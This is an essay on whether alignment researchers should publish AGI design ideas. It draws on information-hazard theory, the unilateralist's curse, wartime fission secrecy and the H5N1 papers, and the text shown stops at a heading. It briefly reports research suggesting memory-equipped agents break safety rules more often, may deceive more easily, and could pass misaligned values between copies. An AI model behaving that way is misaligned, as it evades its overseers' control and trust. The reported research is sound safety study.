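# When alignment researchers should discuss AGI design ideas privately instead of in public

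## The choice between public and private discussion

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Many alignment researchers are looking ahead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. They try to predict how engineers will build AGI so they can find the faults in advance, but a good prediction is close to a suggestion for how to build it. For years, they have disagreed about which of these ideas to discuss on public forums, which to share only with a few colleagues, and which to keep to themselves.

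Suppose a researcher thinks of a better way for an AI agent to store and use memories, and she could post the idea tonight. An agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out a task over many steps, such as searching the web, running code or filling in forms. Under her scheme, the agent would keep a plain-language record of what it did and why, which a supervisor could read and correct. The agent would also stop repeating its mistakes, which is the part customers would pay for.

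Both effects are plausible. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues at IBM (2026) had agents draw one to three short lessons from each past attempt at a task, merged the lessons into guidelines and supplied these on later tasks. With all 191 guidelines, DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 9.5 percentage points more of the tasks in AppWorld, a standard test for agents. In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, DeChant (2025) argued that a stored record of past events could help users monitor and control an agent, provided that they can read, delete and detach the memories and the agent cannot edit them. He also expected memory to make deception easier. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha and Gu (2026) found that agents with memory broke safety rules more often than agents without it, and that the rate rose as memories from unrelated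 tasks accumulated. A safer memory design would therefore meet a real need, and it would probably also be commercially valuable.

Seth Herd, a neuroscientist who moved into alignment research, faced a similar choice. He had limited what he said about adding memory and planning to language models, for fear of speeding up AGI. In 2023, once programmers were building such agents anyway, he published *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* and admitted that by keeping quiet he had "failed to think through the upsides and downsides". In *My research agenda and work* (2026), he added that those early agents had become useful much more slowly than he expected, so it is hard to see what his silence achieved.

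### The kinds of ideas at stake

An idea is capability-relevant if it would help someone build a more powerful AI system, and safety-relevant if it would help someone make AI safer or judge how dangerous it is. Many ideas are both. Research whose results can be used for both protection and serious harm is usually called dual-use research.

Architectures (the layout of a neural network) and training methods are the clearest case, because a general learning technique works wherever anyone applies it. A network that is easier to inspect may spread because it also learns faster. Mechanistic interpretability research identifies the computations inside a neural network that produce its behaviour. It has a safety purpose, but an explanation of how a network does something can also suggest how to make it do that better. In 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described AI agents that ran their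 own experiments on training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it, and that outperformed human researchers. This problem matters for alignment because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, but an automated researcher that works is of interest to everybody.

A single finding about agent design can matter for both safety and capabilities. Anthropic reported that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, which a developer can read as a warning against teams or a recommendation to use them. *Weighted Memory Tree* (2026) covers a memory design tested both on long tasks and against false records planted by an attacker. Some memory ideas focus more on protection, such as *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026), which presents a memory meant to defend the agent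 and describes earlier designs as built only for performance. But safety and capability ideas are unlikely to separate cleanly in general. As Herd pointed out in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), an agent that can learn which folder takes which report can also learn that language-model agents are a type of person, and this might change whom it tries to help. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* treats long-term memory as a way one copy of an AI could pass unwanted values to later copies.

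Theories of how brains learn and think are harder to classify, since nobody knows in advance whether engineers will want them. Herd held back a theory of how the brain produces one thought after another even though its neurons all work at once. He now thinks publishing it would not have sped anything up, because language models overtook brain-inspired designs.

Measurements of what models can do and discoveries of how they fail look safer to share, though they also help developers decide where to invest. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Paul Christiano (2023) argued that sharing such information significantly reduces risk even if it draws more money into the field. He included small improvements in agent design where these are hard to separate from the test results.

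Knowing that an idea is dual-use is not enough to decide whether to share it. In *Anti-slop interventions*, Abram Demski (2025) proposed research to stop AI from producing convincing but wrong answers, because he feared such answers would lead people to adopt safety measures that do not work. He called the research "very probably dual-use" and still wanted to do it. One commenter understood the trade as roughly three days' progress on AI that helps safety research for one day's progress on dangerous abilities. Another put the ratio at one to one, arguing that current AI would become dangerous once it could form correct understandings of complex subjects. In that case the research would speed up both kinds of progress equally, with no net benefit. Demski thought a single scale of safety against capability was too crude, since less error-prone AI would help everyone make fewer mistakes along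 the way. He conceded that if the leading companies would press on even when their own AI indicated that this might be unsafe, sharing almost any capability-relevant idea with them would be a mistake. The disagreement is about what currently limits dangerous AI and how its builders will behave, and researchers cannot settle either question by examining the idea alone.

### Private to whom, and in how much detail

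People often argue as though the choice were between a blog post and silence. There are at least seven settings.

| Setting | What it offers | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal notes | Almost no risk of a leak | Nobody catches the author's mistakes |
| One colleague | A first check by someone who knows the subject | The colleague cannot unlearn the idea |
| A trusted group | Several opinions, ideally conflicting ones | Any member can release the idea alone |
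| An employer | Staff and computers to test it | The employer may want to sell it |
| An outside evaluator or a government | Scrutiny, or a warning to those at risk, without public detail | The recipient may lack the power to act, or have other aims |
| Delayed publication | Time to prepare defences | Someone else may publish first |
| Full publication | Anyone can correct the idea and build on it | Nobody can take it back |

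Tiered sharing means using several of these settings at once, with different amounts of detail for each audience. *Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers how much the level of detail matters. An information hazard is a risk of harm from the spread of true information. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In an idea hazard, the general idea is enough for a capable reader to work out the rest. An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public, because pointing to it saves others the search. The memory researcher's code would be a data hazard, and a one-paragraph sketch of her scheme would be an idea hazard. A remark at a conference that memory is what holds agents back might create an attention hazard without disclosing any design.

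Visible secrecy can also create an attention hazard. Bostrom noted that an adversary who sees someone concealing an idea may infer that it is valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Announcing that one has a dangerous idea about agent memory is therefore a poor way to keep it secret. However, Bostrom's paper catalogues harms, and he deliberately left open how they compare with the benefits of sharing.

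Some people doubt that the middle rows of the table are stable. According to the post *My Mental Model of Infohazards*, a secret can be kept permanently only by zero people, one person or everyone, so a secret held by a small group protects nobody and mostly gives the group an advantage. The post also distinguishes "permanently stable" from "stable for a long time", and this distinction matters a great deal for AGI ideas. The value of temporary secrecy depends on lead time, which is how long others would take to find the idea if its discoverer stayed silent. Keeping a secret for a year is useful if the lead time is a year, but wasted effort if three other teams will publish the idea next month. A modest improvement in agent memory probably has a short lead time, since IBM already sells products that contain its memory system, while a fundamentally different design might have a long one.

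### The arguments for openness and for secrecy

The most familiar argument for public discussion is that other people can find a researcher's mistakes. *Retrospective on the 2022 Conjecture AI discussions*, an account of debates between alignment researchers and staff of AI companies, adds that arguing in public makes it harder for people to change their positions unnoticed and lets each round of argument build on the last. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom explained why outside criticism might especially help safety work. Developers who overrate a system's abilities soon find out when it fails, but those who overrate its safety may not find out until late, so outsiders have more to correct.

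Openness also helps with recruitment. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, and Bostrom expected this to matter most to the best young researchers, who have the most to gain. Newcomers will struggle to learn a subject whose best work circulates in private documents, and a field that cannot recruit will do its safety work more slowly. Openness also serves public accountability, because governments and citizens cannot prepare for systems they do not know about. Bostrom observed, however, that better planning requires openness about abilities, goals and plans, not technical details. Public accountability is therefore a reason to tell the public what an agent with memory can do, but it has little bearing on whether to publish the design.

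The case for secrecy starts with the fact that far more people and money go into making AI powerful than into making it safe, so an idea that serves both ends will probably find more users on the capability side. Bostrom added that safety researchers already share most of their work, so a general increase in openness helps them less than it helps everyone else. He worried more about competition. If a system needs six months of extra work to make it safe after it is otherwise finished, a developer with a long lead has time to do that work. But if rivals have the same algorithms, a developer that pauses may lose the lead to someone less careful. He thought this effect mattered more than any general acceleration of AI, which he expected to be modest.

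Publication is also irreversible. Conjecture, an alignment company in London, called the spread of information "a one-way street" and concluded that researchers should keep work private by default, since they can still publish after thinking it over. This is a good reason to pause before posting but a weaker reason to stay silent, because the safety work that nobody did in the meantime is also lost. Conjecture acknowledged that secrecy can hurt productivity.

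Bostrom did not take a single position on openness, which he wrote has many dimensions, each a matter of degree. He judged openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it does not spill over too much into other kinds of openness. The difficulty with an idea like the memory scheme is meeting that condition. He also suggested that openness about science and code does little harm while advanced AI is far off, since the information will have spread anyway by the time it matters. That argument was easier to rely on in 2017 than at the end of 2026.

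### The unilateralist's curse

A researcher deciding whether to publish an idea may not be the only person who has had it, and any of the others can publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this changes the problem even when everyone is careful and well-meaning. The unilateralist's curse is that when many people can each release something alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone.

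Say that ten researchers have the memory idea and that releasing it would in fact do more harm than good. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging release safe. The chance that a given researcher holds back is 0.95, and the chance that all ten do is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.60. That leaves a 40% chance that at least one of them publishes. In general, with *N* people who each have a probability *p* of making the mistake,

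P(release) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With twenty people the figure is 64%, and with fifty it is 92%. Nobody in this example is individually biased towards publishing. Bostrom and colleagues model each person's estimate of the value of release as the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be too low as too high. The group is biased towards publishing because only the highest estimate determines whether release happens.

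The multiplication is valid only if the ten researchers make their mistakes independently, but alignment researchers often read the same forums and learn from the same people. If all ten would err together or not at all, the chance of release stays at 5%. The chance in a real community is presumably somewhere in between. Shared errors make release less likely, but colleagues with the same blind spot can't catch each other's mistakes there.

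To remedy this, Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which each person should become less willing to act alone, by enough that the curse would be expected to disappear if everyone did the same. They described three ways to do this. The first is to share evidence and discuss it, which is awkward here because telling the others may itself be the disputed act. The second is for each person to estimate the value of release assuming that everyone else with the idea had decided against it. In their worked example, the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1. If only one person has the idea, that person should release it whenever its estimated value is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two people and to 1 with four.

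The third way is to act as the group decides while keeping one's own opinion, for instance by accepting a majority vote. If the ten researchers voted, the chance that six or more would wrongly favour release is under three in a million, although that figure depends even more than the 40% does on their errors being independent. Where no vote is possible, a researcher can imagine one and act on the likely result. Giving every member a veto would be a mistake because, as Bostrom and colleagues pointed out, the curse also works in reverse when any one person can block something. With ten reviewers who each have a 5% chance of objecting wrongly, about 40% of harmless papers would never appear.

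Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge a historical objection to their own argument, that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among those with access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that defiance may have done good mainly because earlier societies were too deferential. Scientists now win honours for being first. The reply seems strong for AI, where careers depend on publishing and few institutions discourage it.

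A researcher rarely knows how many others have had her idea. If many have, the unilateralist's curse is at its worst, and she should distrust her own optimism. But someone else is then also likely to share the idea soon, so she gains little by keeping it private.

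## Physicists and uranium fission, 1939–1940

The physicists who studied uranium in early 1939 also did not know how many rivals they had, and they overestimated the number. A few weeks earlier, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany had split uranium atoms by bombarding them with neutrons, the uncharged particles in an atom's nucleus. If each split, or fission, released new neutrons, these could split more atoms and release more neutrons, in a chain reaction. The reaction grows only if, on average, more than one neutron from each fission splits another atom, and many neutrons escape or are absorbed by other materials. By measuring the number released per fission, physicists could therefore learn whether uranium could run a power station or destroy a city.

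The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment organisation, commissioned a case study of Leo Szilard, the physicist who pressed hardest for secrecy. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), the aim was to check whether Szilard had foreseen a dangerous technology and reduced the risk, and whether this held lessons for AI. Ord (2022) recommended reading the history of the bomb as another traveller's account of a nearby land, since a second technology need not develop in the same way.

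### The first attempt

Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the chain reaction in 1933 without knowing which element could sustain one. In 1935 he proposed to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that physicists share results in the dangerous area only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Britain's leading physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting money, because he had patented the idea, and they found secrecy alien to science. Szilard had foreseen that many people would think it premature to act until it was too late.

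Szilard was in New York when he heard about fission in January 1939. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had also thought of a chain reaction, and Szilard sent word to him through their colleague Isidor Rabi that the subject should be kept secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" According to Szilard's memoir in *The Intellectual Migration*, he and Rabi then went to ask Fermi why. Fermi said it was a remote possibility that fission released neutrons, and when Rabi pressed him, he put it at 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it is the chance of dying. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down something that would probably not happen, while he himself took it to mean assuming that it would happen and taking precautions.

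On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, who was likely to look for the same neutrons. Szilard explained that a chain reaction might lead to bombs, tentatively suggested that physicists keep the subject out of print, and promised to cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot too. He mentioned that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but did not mention secrecy. Weart found that only Columbia and Paris were in fact doing this kind of experiment. No cable came, and the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea.

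In March two Columbia teams, Szilard with Walter Zinn and Fermi with Herbert Anderson, detected the neutrons. Their estimate of about two per fission (the true figure is about 2.5) made a chain reaction seem barely possible. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, argued for holding the papers back. Fermi disagreed, but he said that this was a democracy and he would accept the majority's wish, so he arranged for the journal to delay printing. This was close to the majority vote that Bostrom and colleagues later suggested as a remedy for the unilateralist's curse, with only three voters, who could all meet in Washington.

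Then they learned that Joliot and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski had reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Fermi concluded that there was no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that the crucial number was still unpublished. He argued that if Columbia kept withholding its results, Joliot would have to do the same, because Columbia would know his results and he would not know Columbia's. They agreed to let George Pegram, the head of the physics department, decide.

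While Pegram deliberated, Szilard's friends went ahead. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré and a close friend of Halban, cabled Paris with a detailed version of the 1935 plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, so that the date of receipt would establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was certain that no harm would follow. Meanwhile the physicists would send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark, so that they would still get criticism from the people best able to give it.

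Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, two leading British physicists, quickly backed the plan, and the organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could hide important results from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to hold off publishing. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* was also involved in the plan. The organisers mainly still needed an answer from Paris.

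### Why Joliot refused

Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle. Hitler alarmed him and his colleagues, but they thought a bomb was many years off, if it was possible at all, and that industrial nuclear power would come much sooner. Weart thinks they were right about the bombs people imagined at the time, which would have used tons of natural uranium. Joliot's group also feared that if others published first, they would struggle to raise money for their work on nuclear power. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep to such an unprecedented pact, especially when it seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. Even if everyone kept to it, they expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union, where physicists must already know chain reactions were important.

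A mistake in the press made matters worse. On 24 February the news agency Science Service had reported that Richard Roberts's group at the Carnegie Institution had seen neutrons from uranium. These were delayed neutrons, which appear seconds after a fission and are too few to sustain a chain reaction. A later release nevertheless described the French discovery as a confirmation of Roberts's. To the French, it must have looked as though the Americans were asking for silence after announcing the main result themselves. They cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". The next day Szilard explained the difference between the two findings and asked again, but Joliot replied that he thought they should publish now.

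Some of these objections could have been addressed. Physicists could protect their priority by lodging papers with journals, although a receipt date would probably not have helped them get funding for a reactor. Weart suggests that the French might have found the pact more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. The risk of leaks was harder to address because the scheme relied on sending manuscripts across four countries.

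Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish. In Weart's account, he thought secrecy was hopeless and did not know how many people had already agreed to it. Szilard remembered Pegram giving a different reason. Rabi had visited Illinois, found that the physicist Maurice Goldhaber knew the Columbia results, and concluded that they were no longer secret. But Szilard had told Goldhaber the results himself, and Goldhaber had promised to keep quiet, so his knowing them was not evidence of a leak.

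### What the French paper set off

On 22 April *Nature* published the French team's estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The estimate was too high, which made a chain reaction look easier than it was. It also convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility.

Governments heard about the paper within days. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) describes how the paper led George Thomson of Imperial College, London, to warn the British authorities, and how on 26 April a minister asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to secure as much Belgian uranium as they could. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry about using uranium as an energy source, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office about using it as an explosive. By the end of the month German officials had held a conference and decided to collect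 all the uranium in the country. The paper's influence in the Soviet Union is less certain. The physicist Igor Tamm reportedly told students that the discovery meant a bomb could destroy a whole city, and Weart thinks the paper may have prompted letters from Igor Kurchatov and others to the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

Weart concluded that the attempt at secrecy had "failed disastrously". That is probably too strong, because the general idea was public well before the number was. Fission was on the front page of a Washington newspaper on 28 January, and on 11 February *Science News Letter* raised the possibility of explosives but played it down. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, trace the German army's interest to the first French note, in March, after which the head of army research told his staff to collect every publication on fission.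 Harteck later said he wrote his letter because there was no support for research in those days, so he may have seen the paper mainly as a chance to raise money.

Early government interest was also fragile. By September the British government's chief scientific adviser believed no bomb could be made. British work nearly lapsed before Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated, in the spring of 1940, that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily. Withholding the April paper might have delayed the German project by some months, but there is little sign that it would have prevented the project.

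### The second attempt

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but the Americans kept publishing. Szilard asked Lyman Briggs, who chaired a new government committee on uranium, to do something about it. His scheme now included compensation, perhaps extra salary, for physicists who had not yet made their names, because he thought they gave up a great deal by not publishing. The committee did nothing. In April 1940 an admiral observing one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

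In February Szilard had already sent the *Physical Review* a long paper with calculations showing that a reactor made of uranium and graphite would probably work, and had asked the editor not to print it until further notice. The memoir shows that he was also using the paper as a threat, though Weart presents the delay as restraint. Frustrated by months of official silence, Szilard proposed to publish unless the government asked him not to and took some action. Albert Einstein passed this on in a letter that reached President Roosevelt. The letter led to another meeting of the committee, which asked Szilard to hold the paper back. In April Szilard also persuaded Anderson, then a graduate student, to withhold his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof.

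The next dispute was over carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. A good moderator must absorb very few neutrons. Graphite, a form of carbon, was cheap and available, but nobody knew how many neutrons it absorbed. Anderson and Fermi measured this in the spring of 1940 and found it encouragingly low. Szilard suggested keeping the result secret, and Fermi "really lost his temper". But Pegram had changed his mind since the year before, and Fermi withheld the result at his request.

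In May 1940, Louis Turner at Princeton sent Szilard a paper he planned to publish. Turner had worked out that in a reactor, the common form of uranium would absorb neutrons and turn into a new element, which would probably also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and making it turned out to be the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying an official policy that did not yet exist. He persuaded Turner to delay publication.

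On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process Turner predicted. They had not connected their work with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. The journal reached Berlin in July or August, according to Popp and de Klerk, and showed German physicists which new element to look for. One of them, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, had worked out a similar route to an explosive that same summer. Even without the letter, Turner's idea would therefore have been at most a few months ahead of German work.

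By then Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist who had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, had found a better approach. He proposed that the Academy's National Research Council set up a committee to review sensitive papers before publication. Weart dates the proposal to around the beginning of June, while *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history, dates it to April. Journal editors sent doubtful papers on uranium to Breit, who usually circulated them to a subcommittee of six, including himself. The members commented by post, and Breit told the editors the outcome. Harmless papers were cleared for publication, and sensitive ones went only to a limited number of researchers. Taking part was voluntary, and the government had no role. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their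 original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

That promise addressed the French physicists' earlier fear of losing credit. When a team led by Glenn Seaborg discovered plutonium at the University of California the following winter, it still submitted two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details came out only after the war, as Bernstein notes in *Secrets*.

Breit succeeded within weeks, although Szilard had failed for more than a year. By then the German army was overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier, but that now "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". Breit also had far fewer people to persuade, because the countries at war had already stopped publishing. He needed only American editors and scientists to agree, and he could approach them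 through an established institution. Because papers were reviewed one at a time, scientists did not have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Later reviewers of cryptography and biology papers worked the same way.

In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), the historian Wellerstein described a gradual move from self-censorship by individuals to review by journals, then to secrecy under civilian officials and finally to military secrecy. The people involved at each stage expected the restrictions to be temporary, but they outlasted their purpose. Wellerstein considers this system a more important legacy of Szilard's than Einstein's letter to Roosevelt.

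### Did the carbon secret mislead Germany?

Weart wrote of the second attempt that the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed" if Fermi had published the carbon figure. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured how strongly graphite absorbed neutrons, and their figure was too high. The Germans then gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, a rare form of water that they never had enough of. *Piles of piles* (2020) gives the same account. If this account is correct, withholding Fermi's figure helped to stop a German reactor.

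*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) recalculates the measurements in the German reports. It gives absorption in millibarns, which measure how large a target an atom presents to a neutron. A smaller figure is better for a reactor.

| Estimate of absorption by pure carbon | Millibarns |
| --- | --- |
| Werner Heisenberg's theoretical prediction, 1939 | 3.0 |
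| Anderson and Fermi's secret measurement, April 1940 | 3.0 |
| Bothe and Jensen's measurement, January 1941 | 7.5, give or take 1 |
| Repeat of the American measurement, 1942 | 4.9 |
| Modern value, from Park and colleagues | 3.15 |

Fermi's secret number was the same one Heisenberg had already given the German army. It is close to the modern value, but it was probably wrong for the commercial graphite Fermi tested, whose impurities should have given a reading above 5. Park and colleagues attribute his low result to a flaw in the experimental method.

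They argue that the real difference was in the graphite. Boron absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million can ruin a reactor, and Bothe's sample, the purest that German industry made in quantity, contained more boron than any graphite Fermi considered. Bothe had burned some of it and tested the ash for impurities, but much of the boron had escaped during burning. The same result had puzzled Fermi two weeks earlier, and Szilard guessed the reason. Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen found the boron in the German graphite that April, so the Germans solved the problem within about three months, without American help.

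Knowing about the boron did not change Germany's decision. In February 1942 the German army's review acknowledged the boron but judged it practically impossible to make purer carbon. Germany was short of the coke used to make graphite and needed its supply for steel. Publishing Fermi's number would not have given Germany the unusually pure petroleum coke that the Americans had found in Pennsylvania. The American government also put graphite for the reactor ahead of all other orders.

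Popp and de Klerk disagree with part of this, arguing that the science did not force Germany to give up graphite. They cite a 1947 exchange of letters in which the manufacturer, Siemens, said it could have supplied purer material, and a 1980 analysis which found that a larger amount of the existing graphite would have been enough for the experiment. Park and colleagues answer that Siemens probably had in mind a heat treatment that does not remove boron, and that a reactor made from the existing graphite would have been impractically large. Popp and de Klerk believe that the German scientists avoided making progress because they did not want to encourage political interest in a bomb. They infer this motive from work the scientists did not do, so the claim is harder to test than the chemistry. If they are right, one more encouraging result from America would hardly have changed the scientists'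 minds.

The strongest remaining argument for Weart's view is that a published measurement would have contradicted Bothe's. Heisenberg's 3.0 was only a prediction, and Bothe's experiment seemed to refute it. A conflicting measurement from Fermi might have led the Germans to look for impurities sooner and to take Hanle's finding more seriously. Pegram's decision to keep the number secret was reasonable, since he could not have known any of this and a delay did Columbia little harm. The evidence is much weaker for the larger claim that secrecy determined which country built a reactor.

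### What secrecy hid from the Allies

Weart mentions another effect of keeping Anderson and Fermi's carbon result secret. The French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 were committed to heavy water, and the British followed them in regarding carbon as an unlikely choice. He thinks the result could have changed their approach too. Under the 1939 scheme, they would have received it in manuscript.

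American officials sometimes kept information from their own side. In early 1940 Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee, proposed excluding Szilard and Fermi from a meeting about their own uranium work because the subject was secret, but they attended in the end. In 1941 a British committee concluded that a bomb might be fairly easy for the United States to build. According to Wellerstein, Briggs did not pass on the British report, and a British visitor had to persuade American science administrators in person. But limited sharing had one benefit. An American review committee also reached a favourable conclusion without seeing the British report, so officials had two independent assessments.

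The most serious gap in the Allies' knowledge was about Germany. By April 1940 the American committee had heard, correctly, that a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin had been set aside for uranium research. The news was alarming, but the committee could not tell how small the programme was. Popp and de Klerk estimate that it employed fewer than a hundred people and cost about a thousandth as much as the American bomb project. They found no work on the physics of a bomb, and in 1941 the German army drafted ten of the institute's younger staff. Yet the German-Jewish émigrés at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed their bomb, were convinced they were in a close race. Eugene Wigner, one of Szilard's allies in 1939, warned that Germany might have six plutonium bombs by the end of 1942.

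Germany decided against a large bomb programme in 1942, so the Americans were racing against an opponent who had dropped out. The post *Are you really in a race?* applies this to AGI, advising people to find out whether a race exists before joining one and to be wary when others stress secrecy. The advice is sound, but it is only a weak objection to what Szilard and Breit did. The German programme was hidden by German secrecy, which began in the autumn of 1939, before Breit's committee existed. If American physicists had gone on publishing, they would have shown the Germans how far the American work had got and learned nothing about Germany in return.

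## The bird flu papers of 2011–2012 and the rules that followed

Seventy years after Breit's committee, another group of American scientists had to advise journals on whether to publish dangerous results. This time there was no war, and the US government had paid for the research to protect public health. The H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. It rarely spread from person to person, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread easily. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a model for people.

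The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, had asked for this kind of work. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, the NIH convened a panel in 2006 to choose priorities for bird flu research. One member, Robert Webster, recalled that the panel paid close attention to laboratory safety but that concerns about misuse "didn't really surface". So when the results came in, nobody had planned how to publish them.

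Fouchier presented his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (2012) explains that his team wanted to inform flu researchers and policymakers and deliberately left some details out of the talk. This was tiered sharing, but the talk still revealed that a laboratory could make bird flu spread between mammals, and no editor could later delete that fact.

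### What the board feared and what the authors hoped for

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an independent panel of scientists, lawyers and security specialists, to review both manuscripts. The board's advice was not binding. Eight members received copies in October, with instructions to destroy them after reading. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined the review, along with two dozen non-voting members and advisers. In November the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general findings without the methods and the specific mutations. It had never asked for such a restriction before, and in 2005 it had cleared two papers on reconstructing the 1918 flu virus.

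Board members thought the results were worth publicizing, because they gave governments a reason to prepare for an H5N1 pandemic, but they did not want the methods published. In a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), they warned that the details could help "some person, organization, or government" make a similar virus for harmful purposes. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, disliked redaction on principle and changed his mind only when he saw how easily others could repeat the work. His colleague Michael Osterholm warned that publication could not be undone.

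The researchers replied that health agencies needed the details so that laboratories collecting viruses from poultry and patients could look for the same mutations and warn of them early. They said the data might also help with vaccines. Fouchier added that terrorists could not use his paper as a blueprint because the work took great skill.

Both sides were therefore arguing over the same list of mutations, which laboratories could use to recognize a dangerous virus and an attacker could use to make one. The benefit of publishing the list depended largely on whether laboratories could use it soon, which some board members doubted. In the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), a minority pointed out that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread. Viruses in nature might also evolve along a different path, in which case watching for the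 laboratory's mutations could distract from more important ones.

### Why nobody could carry out the redaction

When the government accepted the board's advice in December, it promised a way to give the full details to people with a legitimate need, but no system for doing so existed. The board had recommended in 2007 that the government develop procedures for communicating sensitive research, including restricted publication, but this had little effect because scientists resisted cumbersome new rules.

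In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, including both lead researchers, journal editors and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security, they read the full and redacted versions of both papers. They then considered a system of restricted access, which would need someone to set the criteria, decide on each request and send the information securely. Recipients in many countries would also have to keep it confidential. They concluded that nobody could arrange this quickly enough. They also noted that the methods were not new, so knowledgeable scientists could work out what the editors had removed. In Bostrom's terms, the board had treated the papers as a data hazard, but the idea alone was probably enough for the most capable readers to work out the details.

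Many people already had the details, too. About 45 board members and advisers had taken part in the review, besides the authors' laboratories and the journals' referees, and now the Geneva participants had read the papers. There is no sign that any of them leaked a manuscript, but a letter Osterholm wrote complaining about the board's next meeting reached *Science* and *Nature* within days.

Redaction would also have strained an international agreement. In 2011, after years of dispute, WHO's member states agreed that countries would share flu samples and receive benefits such as vaccines in return. Officials in Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, saw redaction as withholding results from them. An access system run by the United States might have excluded some of the people with the best reason to see the data.

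The Geneva group preferred full publication after a delay for safety reviews and public explanation. According to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012), a report from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, two participants disagreed: Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, and Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that had funded the research. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, suggested that the result partly reflected who attended. Most participants were scientists, and WHO wanted to protect its virus-sharing agreement. He added that "How safe is safe enough?" was a question for society, not for experts with a stake in the answer.

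### The reversal

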